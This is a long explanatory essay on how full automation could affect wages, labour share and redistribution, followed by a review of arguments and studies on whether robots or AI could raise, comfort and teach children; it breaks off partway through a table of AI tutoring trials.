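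Human workers could also be hard to fit into production designed for machines that think thousands of times faster, as Trammell agreed in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A future employer may not want a person for even the last tenth of a job, just as an employer today may not let AI do nine-tenths of a job if it does that part badly.

### Restrepo's model of wages

Restrepo's model puts a limit on wages once machines can do all work. It has five steps:

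1. Computing can do every kind of work, although some kinds need much more of it than others, and the supply of computing grows without limit. For physical work, "computing" includes the energy that the machines use.
2. Work is of two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work also grows or becomes immensely valuable. Restrepo's likely examples include energy, food, science and defence. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size without holding back growth. In his usage, work can be a bottleneck even when machines can do it.
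3. Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, it could not keep up with the rest of the economy. Its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile.
4. Workers then earn what the computing that could replace them is worth. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 50 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth 40 cents, the nurse earns at most $20 an hour. People in supplementary work earn less than their own limit, since otherwise employers would automate that work too.
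5. Total wages level off while output keeps growing with computing. The labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, therefore tends to zero.

Suppose it would take 100 units of computing to replace all human work, and each unit produces one unit of output:

| Units of computing | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
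| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Nobody's wage falls in this example, but workers get a shrinking share of total income. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with at most about 10²⁸ for the brains of eight billion people. He gives an estimate of only 10²¹ for existing computers, so labour's share may not get close to zero for a long time.

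The limit on wages holds only if machines can do everything. If a single bottleneck task stayed impossible for them, growth would slow and the people who did that task could earn more and more. Labour's share of income vanishes only if computing keeps growing. If physical limits or governments stopped that growth at 900 units in the example, workers would keep 10% of income.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than they were before the machines. If they were lower, a group of people could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument holds only if human skill and computing are the only scarce resources. As Restrepo acknowledges, it fails if the zone has to compete with machines for land or energy, as bread does in the earlier example. It also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose badly while others gained.

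How suddenly workers lost out would depend on what limited automation. If computing was scarce, wages would adjust gradually. If computing was plentiful but nobody knew how to automate the last task in a job, people who could do that task might earn a large premium until someone wrote a program to do it.

### Work that people want from people

Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a machine's lack of a human touch, for example in therapy. But if customers value a service partly because a human provides it, no amount of computing can fully replace the human, and Restrepo's limit on wages would not apply to that work.

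Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, thinks such work could become a large part of the economy. He predicts in *What will be scarce?* that workers will move into it much as 40% of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices. He includes more than ballet and handmade pottery. For example, a machine might do most of a doctor's job, while patients still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person.

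Imas has some experimental evidence for this preference. He told Patel about an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more when they thought a person had made it than when they thought AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, their bids for the human-made print fell a lot, but their bids for the AI print did not change. Imas concludes that buyers value a connection with the artist. The experiment doesn't show how much people would pay for a human accountant, or whether they would feel the same way after decades of living with better machines.

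The labour share also depends on how much more people buy when machine-made goods get cheaper. Suppose people spend $60 on human services and $40 on goods made entirely by machines, and the price of those goods falls to a hundredth of what it was. If people buy ten times as many, they spend $4 on them, and human services make up 94% of spending. If they buy a thousand times as many, they spend $400, and human services make up 13%.

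Trammell expects the second outcome, though he thinks it could go either way. He imagines a medieval Mongolian economist predicting that people will eventually have enough horses, yurts and yogurt and will spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Computing is a counterexample, because its share of the economy has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold.

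Saving could also reduce the labour share. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares, though he could spend it on dancers and martial arts instructors. If the people who want ever more machines also save the most, they will eventually own most of the wealth and spend little of it on human services.

Shulman doubts that people would still prefer human service, even from nannies, if machines were much better at it. He also points out that if incomes were fairly equal, anyone who wanted an hour of another person's service would have to work about an hour to pay for it. Most people would probably prefer the free time. This second argument is weaker if a few rich owners employ everyone else, because the owners can pay out of profits.

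Imas says economists lack the data to settle this because nobody has systematically measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of work.

### What machines can do and what firms adopt

Even where people don't mind whether a human or a machine serves them, companies may take years to replace workers with machines that could do their jobs. In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, Song (2026) assumes that as costs fall and companies reorganise, the share of work done by machines rises towards the share they could do. Song also predicts that profits will fall towards zero as machines replace workers, but this follows from the assumption that only human work creates new value, which most economists reject.

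Telephone operators are an example of slow adoption. Imas told Patel that automating their work took about 20 years, from 1920 to 1940, although the technology already existed. Many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs. Licensing rules and legal liability can also protect jobs. For example, a client may pay a lawyer partly so that someone is responsible if the advice is wrong.

Tasks within a job can depend on one another too. Trammell told Epoch AI about an example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher who worked with OpenAI. Mishkin had to email him an explanation of a problem and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. A machine that can do half of her job may save her no time. If it can later handle the call as well, it could replace all of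 that work at once.

Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, thinks adoption could speed up sharply when machines can manage companies, because companies will no longer have to wait for slow human managers to work out how to use them. A company that kept its human managers might lose business to rivals run by machines. This would only require machines to be cheaper or faster at enough tasks, not better at all of them.

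### Who would own the machines

If Restrepo is right, nearly all income would eventually go to the people who own the computing power. Many people own little of such capital. Patel says most Americans' capital is mainly a house, which is of little use for building robots or running AI.

Imas calculated that an economy without wages is unlikely to collapse, despite some people's worry that nobody could afford its products. For it to collapse, owners would have to stop increasing their spending and also refuse to invest what they didn't spend. As long as they kept ordering data centres and robots, output could keep growing. This offers little reassurance to people without wages, because the economy could grow without their purchases.

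There would be plenty to share, though. If output rose a hundredfold, a tax of just 1% would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. Shulman is therefore not worried about poverty, provided that governments keep redistributing something like the share of output they do now. They could do so in several ways:

- **Universal basic income** pays everyone a regular sum. Imas worries about making people who cannot earn a living depend on whoever is in office.
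- **A negative income tax** guarantees a minimum and reduces the payment as people earn more. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a 50% tax on earnings, someone who earns nothing gets $20,000 and someone who earns $10,000 ends up with $25,000. People who earn more than $40,000 pay in. A future government could abolish this scheme too.
- **Universal basic capital** gives everyone shares or other assets. People would then own property instead of relying on a yearly budget, but somebody has to choose the assets, and today's leading AI company might fail.
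- **Public ownership of computing** is one of Restrepo's suggestions. The state would treat computing like land or another natural resource and distribute the income from it.

One reason to combine these schemes is that a negative income tax could help as soon as it became law, whereas shares might take years to pay out enough to live on. Trammell suggests that a government could tax consumption and use the money to buy shares for everyone. This would avoid seizing one company just because it was well known to voters.

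The hardest period could come before machines had made society much richer. If a machine does a $200,000 engineer's job for $190,000, the engineer loses her whole salary but the employer saves only $10,000, far too little to compensate her. Trammell thinks such a period is possible but unlikely to last, because machines that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow quickly. Even small savings might then earn a lot. At a return of 30% a year, $10,000 would become about $138,000 in ten years.

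People in poor countries may have neither savings nor a government that can tax the machines' owners. Trammell and Imas suggest that these countries buy a broad range of shares early and teach people to use AI. How well this works depends on who makes the profits. Electricity mostly benefited the people and businesses that used it, whereas much of the profit from social media went to a few platforms. If AI turns out like electricity, a country such as Nigeria could share in the gains through an ordinary index fund, but that fund might miss most of the profits if a few privately held companies keep them.

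## What raising a child consists of, and whether a machine could do it better

If machines did all the paid work, parents would have far more time for their children. They could also let machines raise the children. Whether a machine would do this better depends on which part of child-rearing people have in mind, and on whether raising a child is a job at all.

### The parts of the job

| Part | What "better" would mean | When the result would show | Where a machine might have an edge |
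|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the child safe | Fewer serious injuries, without banning useful risks | Injuries at once, timidity after years | Attention |
| Bodily care | A fed, clean and rested child who has had gentle handling | Hours to weeks | Patience, and knowledge of symptoms |
| Teaching | A child who understands more and still wants to learn | Minutes to years | Patience, attention and knowledge |
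| Comfort and attachment | A child who calms down when upset and explores with confidence | Minutes for tears, years for confidence | Patience and attention |
| Discipline and moral example | Good behaviour when nobody is watching | Years | Patience |
| Decisions on the child's behalf | Choices that the grown child can accept | Up to decades | Knowledge |
| A bond that lasts into adulthood | Parent and grown child still matter to each other | Decades | None that is obvious |

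A machine's clearest advantage is attention. It doesn't sleep or get distracted, so it might catch a toddler at the top of the stairs when a parent would not. Individual families could hardly see the benefit. If one child in 1,000 suffers a certain injury each year, a machine that halves the risk would prevent one injury a year among 2,000 children. A machine could also reduce injuries by never letting a child climb anything, and the harm from that would take years to appear.

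Knowledge helps most with illness and schoolwork. A machine could compare a rash with thousands of others, or find a fifth way to explain fractions after four have failed. Knowledge helps less with a decision such as whether a shy child should change schools, because nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out.

A machine's patience has drawbacks as well as benefits. A baby benefits from a carer who is still calm at three in the morning, but an older child has to learn that other people get tired and have wishes of their own, which is hard to learn from a carer who never gets tired. Children also learn morals by example. A father who gives up his Saturday to help a neighbour shows his daughter that generosity can mean giving up something you value. A machine that gives up nothing by helping can explain generosity, but it sets a weaker example.

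The parts of raising a child also depend on one another. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, the robotics researchers Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) consider robots that might one day take over the "dull and dirty" work of changing nappies, bathing and feeding. They think this could be going too far, because these routines help to build the relationship between a child and her main carer. If parents left the routines to a robot and did only the cuddling themselves, the cuddling might do less to strengthen that relationship.

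### Shulman's robot nanny

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman explains why he doubts that people would go on preferring human nannies. He discusses a claim, which he tentatively attributes to the computer scientist Tim Berners-Lee, that nobody would ever want a robot to look after their children. Shulman suspects that people who say this are picturing today's robots. He asks them to imagine a mature technology instead:

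- The nanny gives one child its full attention day and night. Shulman notes that individual tutoring is one of the best-measured ways to improve how children do at school.
- It is better than the best human nanny alive, and funnier, and it draws on experience with millions of other children.
- It never abuses the child or gets lazy when the parents go out.
- It provides excellent medical care in an emergency.
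- It can forget confidential information, as a human nanny cannot.
- The parents decide what it aims for, including how much the child bonds with it and how much with them.

Such a nanny would also be cheap. Round-the-clock care takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, and at $20 an hour it would cost about $175,000 a year. Hardly any family buys that much care, because parents do most of it unpaid. Rob Wiblin puts the price of a brain's 20 watts at under a cent an hour. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, so an equally efficient machine would need less than 5 cents of electricity an hour. If its body cost $20,000 and lasted five years, that would add about 46 cents an hour, bringing the total to roughly 50 cents, a fortieth of the human price.

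Shulman assumes a machine more skilled than any human, so naturally it beats a typical nanny. His points about price and availability are more informative, because they would also hold for a machine that was merely adequate. Many exhausted parents might accept an adequate carer that was available at three in the morning and cost 50 cents an hour.

The idea that a child's bond with a machine nanny could be adjusted is the least convincing part. Babies tend to become attached to whoever notices what they need and responds well. If the nanny is much better at this than the parents, the child may turn to it first, and the simplest way to weaken that bond would be to make the nanny respond less well. Parents might then have to choose between getting the best care for their child and being the people the child turns to first.

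Cheap robot nannies could also lead to larger families. Deseret News' *Could robot housekeepers spark new baby boom* (2025) raises the possibility that household robots could help reverse the fall in birth rates by taking over some of the work of raising children. American women now have fewer than 1.6 children on average. In a conversation with Rodriguez about parenthood, Wiblin argues that money cannot be the main cause of the fall, since richer people don't have many more children, and he blames the rising value of the time that parents give up. If he is right, robot nannies could raise birth rates by giving parents much of that time back.

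Wiblin's other explanations give the idea less support. Parents expect more of themselves than they used to, and might respond to better care by raising their standards again. The share of people aged 25 to 35 in the European Union who are in couples has also dropped by 20% since 1990, and robot childcare would not reverse that. Shulman notes that even if everyone wanted large families, the time needed for pregnancy and growing up would limit human population growth to about 4% a year. The population would then double every 18 years or so, far more slowly than his machine economy.

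### The Sharkeys' case and the replies to it

Noel and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, were writing about much simpler machines, the childcare robots that companies in Japan and South Korea were then developing. These could recognise faces, set quizzes and send pictures of a child to a parent's phone. The Sharkeys objected to robots as the only or nearly the only carers, especially for children up to five. They did not object to robots as toys, or in classrooms and therapy, and they thought occasional care by a robot might do no more harm than a few hours of television.

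The Sharkeys' main argument concerns attachment, a young child's lasting bond with particular caregivers, whom she turns to for safety. To form a secure attachment, a child needs a carer who understands her signals and responds to what caused them. A robot might detect tears and play a soothing song. But the child could be crying because she has lost a toy, because someone has hurt her, or because her parents argued the night before, and she needs something different in each case. Children also readily believe that robots have thoughts and feelings, so a child may come to depend on a carer that keeps misunderstanding her. The Sharkeys predicted that she would at best form an insecure attachment, and would more likely develop an attachment disorder.

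They conceded that a robot would be better than nothing for children who suffer extreme neglect. But they feared that officials short of money would use the same argument in places that really needed more staff.

Some of their objections concern power, and more capable software would not remove them. A robot that can stop a girl from running into traffic can also take away her doughnut because it calculates that she is getting fat. It could also record her entire childhood, and if she told it that her parents were hurting her, they might find out before the authorities did. Shulman's nanny could forget what she said, but somebody has to decide what it forgets, and abusive parents could use that control to hide the abuse.

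The law gave little guidance on leaving a child with a robot. The Sharkeys describe a British case, reported in 2004, in which two parents went to work and left their 16-month-old alone at home about three times, for up to three hours each time. The child came to no physical harm, but the court sentenced both parents to two years in prison. The Sharkeys thought neglect would be hard to prove if the parents had left a robot that watched the child and raised the alarm, and if they could get home within a couple of minutes. Courts would then have to decide how far from home the parents could be.

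*Interaction Studies* published the paper in 2010 with replies from other researchers. *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) reports that nearly all the replies agreed that leaving children entirely to robots would be a bad idea. The possible exception was by Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse, who thought progress in robotics would prevent the worst outcomes because engineers could build robots that hold children's interest for long periods. The Sharkeys answered that robots' ability to hold children's interest for that long was part of the problem.

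Several critics doubt that anyone would use robots in this way. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson predicts that manufacturers will sell the robots as toys or monitors to avoid liability, and that parents will discover for themselves that a robot keeps a child busy, as they did with television. Bryson expects that someone will still have to be close enough to handle emergencies, though that person may be able to look after more children without becoming exhausted. In *Strange carers*, Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010) expect that children will still form their main bonds with humans if robots provide only part of the care.

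Zoll and Spielhagen replied that the Sharkeys had not gone far enough. They argued that even part-time robot care could affect how a child forms attachments, because an interactive robot, unlike a television, invites a relationship. They also wanted evidence that robots benefit children, not just that they do no harm. Bryson worried that some children might come to prefer robots because robots are more predictable than parents and friends. She added that a predictable companion might instead give some children comfort and a stronger sense of their own worth.

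The Sharkeys defended their focus on the extreme case as an engineer's method of testing a system until it breaks, then working back to find where the trouble began. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how many hours a week with a robot are too many, which most parents would want to know. The critics are probably right that few parents would plan to hand over all of their child's care. Whitby, another commentator, described how it could happen anyway if parents begin by limiting the robot's hours, then relax the limit as their own working hours grow.

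The Sharkeys deliberately left "super smart machines" out of their discussion, so their argument doesn't contradict Shulman's. If a machine understood why a child was crying as well as a good parent does, the Sharkeys' main objection would no longer apply.

### Whether parenting is a task

Some people would still deny that such a machine could be better at parenting. In *Has Philosophy Affected Your Parenting?*, a Daily Nous discussion among philosophers, one contributor objects to the idea that parents can succeed, because being a parent is "simply having a relationship with certain special obligations". Children who have wonderful relationships with their parents may still grow up to be depressed or poor.

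Raising a child involves both tasks and a relationship. Parents can meet their obligations well or badly, and a mother who forgets to feed her baby has failed at a task. A machine could therefore outperform parents at feeding, teaching and much else. But it could not have a better relationship with the child on the parents' behalf, because its relationship with the child would be a different one that replaced theirs. Similarly, if a man sends a witty stranger to visit his sick friend in his place, the friend may have a more entertaining afternoon, but the man has not become a better friend.

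The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift have set out what would be lost in that exchange. Brighouse and Swift (2014), in *The Goods of Parenting*, begin by asking why children should have parents at all. Experts on babies could hand them on to experts on toddlers, or the state could raise them in institutions with well-qualified staff. Their answer is that parents and children get "familial relationship goods" from each other, benefits that no other relationship can fully replace. Four features make the relationship unusual:

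- The child depends on the parent completely and cannot leave.
- The parent routinely overrules the child for her own good, for example by locking away the bleach. Treating a husband or wife like this would be disrespectful.
- The parent shapes the values by which the child will later judge her own life, and must also prepare her to reject the parent's values.
- The child shows her love and fears without restraint, while the parent often has to hold back anger, amusement or disappointment.

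Shulman's nanny might manage all four. Brighouse and Swift also claim that a good parent does not spend all his time working out what is best for the child, and the nanny would have more trouble with that. In their example, a father believes he has a duty to join a political demonstration and can't find a babysitter. The zoo would be better for his daughter, but he may take her to the demonstration as long as it does her no harm. They argue that children need parents who care about other things. If a father checked everything he said against his daughter's interests, he would never really share himself with her, and she would miss the intimacy she needs.

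A machine that optimises every moment for the child would have no interests apart from her. Its developers could give it a love of gardening and let it sometimes choose the garden over the child, but if it gardened only because that was good for her, the gardening would still be a form of childcare. To have a separate interest, it would have to care about the garden for its own sake.

Brighouse and Swift also argue that raising a child is so valuable to many adults that society should let adequate parents do it, even if someone else would do it better. On this view, the existence of a machine that was better at raising children would not justify taking them away from adequate parents. Critics reply that authority over a child cannot be justified by its benefits to the person who holds it. *Why the Family?* (Ferracioli 2015) objects instead that the interests Brighouse and Swift identify don't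 account for the different stages and cultural settings of family life.

Even if only the child's interests count, a machine that gives better care isn't always a reason to replace the parents. A six-year-old who loves her parents would lose them. A newborn has hardly any bond to lose, so the case for a machine would be strongest at birth, when the parents' own claim to raise the child would matter most to the decision.

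### A childhood with a perfect imitation

Suppose a machine raises a girl called Mina from birth. It looks human, and nobody could tell its behaviour from that of a loving parent. She grows up healthy, kind and confident. When she turns eighteen, she learns that it is a machine. Was anything missing from her childhood?

People who count only outcomes would say that she lacked nothing, at least until her birthday, because she had every benefit that a loving parent's behaviour can give. Her shock at the truth is an outcome too, so they might recommend telling her when she is three, as many adoptive parents do. Or they might recommend never telling her, which is harder to accept, since they would have no reason to object to a lifelong lie if it did no harm while it lasted.

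Mina's case also poses a problem for the definition of "better than humans" used here, which relies on the judgement of the people affected. She would have called her upbringing good at seventeen but might not at nineteen, though only her knowledge of it has changed. Her later judgement seems the better guide because it is based on the facts.

Other people think that love requires feeling. If the machine felt nothing, nobody loved Mina, and she was wrong for eighteen years about the most important relationship in her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* (2018) supports this view. It says that robots could provide material care, such as food and washing, but that genuine companionship, affection and sympathy plausibly require access to another individual's mind. Brighouse and Swift point out that people can believe all their lives that something is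 good for them when it isn't, so Mina's happiness doesn't settle the matter.

Human parents pretend too. Brighouse and Swift approve of a father who, out of love for his child, shows a kindness he doesn't feel so that her day ends well. The machine in this version pretends without loving the child. It is more like a human mother who felt nothing for her daughter but acted the part perfectly for eighteen years. Most people would probably say that the daughter had missed something. If so, Mina lacked somebody who cared about her, and it matters much less that her carer was not human.

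A third group holds that the machine might have loved her. Hot Air's *Let's embrace robot relationships* (2018) argues that a robot that behaves and functions as a human does could sustain a meaningful relationship, unless living tissue is magic or the mind is separate from the body. On this account, people's own loving attachments are products of evolution and culture. But the argument applies only to a machine that works like a human as well as behaving like one, and the description of Mina's carer covers only its behaviour. Developers could use recordings of loving parents to train a machine to imitate them perfectly, and it would say "I love you" in the same tone whether or not it felt anything. To find out whether her carer loved her, Mina would have to learn how it worked inside, and nobody yet knows what internal workings would show that it did.

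If the machine did love the child, Shulman's adjustable bond would mean altering somebody's love to suit the customer. The machine might also deserve a say in whether it spends eighteen years raising the child.

### Adoption, nannies and boarding schools

Parents have always handed over some of this work to other people. Adoption transfers all of it, including the responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* observes that adoptive parents are parents because they take on the role, so a biological tie isn't necessary. This removes the objection that a machine has no biological tie to the child. It doesn't show that a machine could take on the role, since an adopted child gets another person who can love her and answer for her in court.

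A nanny may do most of the daily care while the parents keep the authority. Brighouse and Swift think this can come close to parenthood, and they call it a tragedy that the parents can end the relationship whenever they like. A robot nanny's position would be even less secure. A child could lose her main carer if her parents returned the robot or missed a payment, or if the manufacturer went bankrupt or stopped supporting the model, and an update could change the robot's personality.

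Boarding schools take over supervision, discipline and teaching for much of the year. A changing group of staff provides the care, and parents choose a school partly for the values it teaches. Boarding is a fairly good precedent for putting a machine in charge of a twelve-year-old's homework and bedtime. It is a poor precedent for giving a baby to a machine, because boarders have usually spent several years at home first.

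In all three cases, the people who take over can refuse an instruction. A nanny who thinks a punishment is cruel can decline to carry it out, or call the police. Whether a machine could do so would depend on who set its aims.

### Who sets the aims

Suppose a machine rates two ways for a nine-year-old to get to school. Walking alone scores 6 for safety and 9 for independence, and walking with the machine scores 9 and 3. If safety and independence count equally, the child walks alone, by 15 points to 12. If safety counts three times as much, the machine goes too, by 30 to 27. Human parents also weigh safety against independence, but roughly and inconsistently, while a machine would apply the chosen weights every morning for years.

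Shulman gives the choice to the parents, but Brighouse and Swift would allow them less freedom. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), they defend only the parental rights that a good relationship between parent and child requires. *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* applies the same approach to faith and concludes that parents overstep their authority when they deliberately try to influence their children's religious views. Parents cannot avoid having some influence on children they live with, but any setting they chose for a machine would be deliberate. Parents who left most of the relationship to a machine would also weaken their claim to choose its settings, because on this account the relationship justifies their authority.

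The state already forbids neglect and could set minimum standards for machines, such as requiring them to report abuse. If it set in detail how machines weigh different goals in raising children, officials would decide how obedient or ambitious each child should be, at home as well as at school.

The maker will have a large influence regardless of the law, because many parents will never change the default settings. A company that charges by the month earns more if a child cannot bear to part with its product. If Bryson is right about liability, that company may also insist that it is selling a toy. *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* points out that nobody thinks a stranger may raise someone else's child in the stranger's religion. It is hard to see why a manufacturer should have more freedom than a stranger.

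The adult the child will become perhaps has the best claim to judge her upbringing, since it is her life. But nobody can ask her until the upbringing is over, and a machine that aimed only at her later approval could succeed by raising someone who approves of everything. Brighouse and Swift suggest the better aim of raising a person who can judge her own interests and reject her parents' values if she sees fit. They admit that this is hard for parents, who want to protect a child they love, to see her live by their idea of a good life, and to keep her close. Letting her go might be easier for a machine, unless its maker had given it a reason to keep her close.

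## What is known about machines that teach and care for children

Researchers know a good deal about what young children need from human carers, but much less about how well machines can provide it. Children can learn from machines and sometimes take comfort in them, but the experiments have lasted from a few minutes to a few months, and no study has followed a child through years of care by a machine.

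### The Bucharest experiment

The strongest evidence about early care comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began in Romania in 2001. They studied 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in six institutions, and randomly assigned 68 to move to foster families and 68 to stay. Without random assignment, foster parents might have picked the healthiest children, which would have made foster care look better than it was. Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the project recruited and paid the foster parents. The researchers also followed 72 local children who had always lived with their own families.

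The institutions fed, clothed and housed the children. But staff worked in shifts, and one carer often looked after a dozen or more children.

| Result | Assigned to stay | Assigned to foster care | Always with own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental score at 42 months | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| IQ at 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| Secure attachment at 42 months | 18% | 49% | 65% |

The first two rows come from *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson and colleagues, 2007). The attachment figures come from Smyke and colleagues (2010), who watched how each child behaved when a carer left the room and came back. At four and a half, 44% of the children assigned to stay had an emotional disorder such as anxiety or depression, compared with 22% of those assigned to foster care. Foster care helped much less with attention and behaviour problems. The effect of foster care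 on IQ was still detectable at 18.

These figures probably understate the benefit of a family, because many children assigned to stay in institutions later left, but the researchers still counted them in their original group.

Children placed earlier did better. Those placed before 18 months had an average developmental score of 94 at 42 months, while those placed after age two had about 80. Age at placement was not random, so this comparison is weaker than the main one.

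The Bucharest experiment implies that a machine that only fed, washed and watched a child would probably do serious harm, because the institutions provided all of that and children there were still harmed. It doesn't show that a carer must be human, since both groups had human carers. Foster homes differed from institutions in many ways at once, including stable carers, conversation, toys and affection. A machine could provide some of these, and wouldn't work in shifts. But a baby might not be able to form a secure attachment to it, and the results suggest that the harm from lacking one in the first two years would be hard to undo.

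### Why replies matter

Babies learn poorly from screens. In a 2003 experiment by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, nine-month-old American babies spent 12 sessions with adults who read and played with them in Mandarin. Afterwards, they could distinguish two Mandarin sounds about as well as babies in Taiwan. Other babies got the same material from video or audio recordings and learned nothing measurable. Kuhl explains this with a "social gate", the idea that young brains are built to learn through social interaction.

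In *Skype Me!*, Roseberry and colleagues (2014) tried to find out which differences between a live person and a recording affect children's learning. They taught new verbs to children aged 24 to 30 months. The children learned from an adult in the room and from an adult on a live video call, but not from a recording of an adult talking to another child. Both the call and the recording used a screen, so the important difference was probably that the adult on the call responded to the child.

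Machines can now respond to children too. Ying Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story from either an adult or a talking software agent. Some children in each group also answered questions during the story. These conversations helped them understand it, and the agent helped about as much as the adult. The software was far simpler than today's language models, but it matched an adult at only one small part of teaching and caring for children, in a single session, with questions that people had prepared.

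### Comfort from robots

*Child-Robot Bonding as a Safe Haven* (Nozawa and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a machine as a source of comfort. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes it as a controlled study in homes, using robots that offer touch and warmth but do not speak. Children bonded with the robots within days. While their mothers were away, the children used the robots as a "safe haven" to go to for comfort when frightened and a "secure base" to explore from when calm. These are the two main functions of an attachment figure.

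Jedlička expects robots that can also talk to seem even more like members of the family, but acknowledges there is no conclusive evidence on long-term substitution. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because many children already use a blanket or a stuffed animal for comfort while a parent is out, which doesn't mean these objects could raise them. A study of children who had no mother to wait for would be a harder test of whether a robot could raise a child.

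In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned 70 children aged 7 to 10 to take a standard stress test with or without a robot present. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, children with the robot reported no less stress than those without it.

Touch may explain part of the difference. *Socially assistive robots in child healthcare* compared several ways of using a robot to calm children and found that children who hugged the robot trusted it most. Children also noticed that the robot seemed to breathe, which may have made it feel alive. A manufacturer could add breathing to any robot, even one that looked after children badly, so this kind of trust is poor evidence of good care.

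### Whether children trust the right machines

Research on children's trust in robots is extensive but weak. *Child robot relationship formation* (Van Straten, 2019) reviewed 86 papers from 2000 to 2017. Children tended to feel closer to robots that responded to them, but findings about trust were inconsistent. Children saw robots as neither alive nor lifeless, and seemed likely to form social relationships with them. Younger children enjoyed the robots more, were more willing to treat them as human, and were less sensitive to how the robots behaved towards them.

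That last finding is worrying for childcare because the children who most need a responsive carer may be the worst at noticing when they don't have one. A toddler's enthusiasm for a robot is therefore weak evidence that the robot is a good carer.

In a later analysis, Stower and colleagues (2021) started with 414 papers but could combine only 20. They found tentative evidence that children trust a robot's competence less when it is more humanlike. Many of the studies had too few children to detect anything but large effects, and they measured trust in different ways. Telling a robot a secret and believing its answer to a sum are both forms of trust, but a child might do one and not the other.

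Robots may also influence how children behave. NTT (2025), a Japanese telecommunications company, notes that by about the age of five, children share more and cheat less when they know someone is watching. Its researchers tested whether a robot has the same effect on 112 five-year-olds, some of whom had already met a robot that talked and gestured. Sharing sweets in front of a robot would not show that a child will grow up generous. NTT's *Empathetic Robots* (2026) argues that a friendly robot might, under the right conditions, support children who get little individual attention from adults.

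### Days, weeks and months

Studies in homes are rarer and shorter. For *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues lent a small robot to ten American families for a week. Most of the children were aged 9 to 12. The robot asked them about their school day, helped them plan the next one and reminded them to get ready in the morning. It also danced and told jokes. Parents said it helped them find out what was happening at school and took over some of their chores.

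In one week-long home trial, every family had the robot, so there was no comparison group, and the trial was short enough that novelty could explain much of the enthusiasm. Most of the households earned at least $100,000 a year. Four other families dropped out before the robot arrived, one because it felt no need for such help. *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion* tested its robot in homes for only four days and relied on interviews and satisfaction ratings.

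Longer studies have taken place in schools and nurseries. *The robot that stayed*, a paper about families living with a retired robot, describes two of them. In the first, a humanoid spent nine weeks in a primary school. The children were very excited at first and played with it less over time, but by the eighth week they treated it as a normal member of the class. In the second, a robot called QRIO spent several hours a day in a toddlers' playroom over a few months, and the children's interest faded despite efforts to keep its behaviour fresh.

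Fading interest, though a problem for a toy, might not be one for a carer, because a child who feels safe often ignores her parents for long stretches. The studies measured how much children played with the robots, so they can't show whether the children were bored with the robots or had begun to take them for granted. The longest study lasted only a few months, about 2% of an eighteen-year childhood.

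### Training a machine to give comfort

Some developers try to build attachment theory into the machine. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DINOCOMPANION*, trained a robot's AI model on recordings of 128 carers and children aged two to ten. Raters gave possible replies a preference score *p* from 1 to 7 and a risk score *r* from 0 to 4. A reply might be risky because it discouraged a child from exploring, for example. Training favoured replies with a high value of

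p − λ(1 + u)r

Here λ is the weight on risk, which started at 0.45, and *u* measures how uncertain the model is. Suppose a child is struggling with a puzzle. An exciting reply scores 7 for preference and 2 for risk, while a calmer one scores 6 and 0. If the model is certain (*u* = 0), the exciting reply totals 6.1 and the calmer one 6, so the robot picks the exciting one. If *u* rises to 0.5, the exciting reply's total falls to 5.65 and the robot picks the calmer one. The robot therefore becomes more cautious when it is unsure, which seems right for a carer. A separate filter replaces any reply above a fixed level of risk with a refusal.

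The developers also wrote a test of ten skills, such as recognising emotions and comforting a child after a separation. Their model scored 57%, compared with 53% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the secure-base tasks it scored 73%, close to the 78% scored by human experts. The training data and the test both came from recordings of 128 carer–child pairs, apparently the same ones, which may have given their model an advantage. Newer general models might score higher. The test measures how well a model judges and responds to recorded scenes, so a high score doesn't show that a child would feel safe with it.

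### Trials of AI tutors

Teaching is easier to test, because pupils can take an exam without the machine afterwards. Four controlled trials published in 2025 show how much the results depend on the way pupils use AI:

| Trial | Learners | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary pupils | Four 90-minute sessions | Ordinary chatbot: 17% lower marks once it was removed. Tutor version: no clear difference |
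| De Simone and colleagues | Nigerian secondary pupils | Six weeks | English scores 0.23 standard deviations higher |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard physics students | Two lessons | Scores 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations higher |
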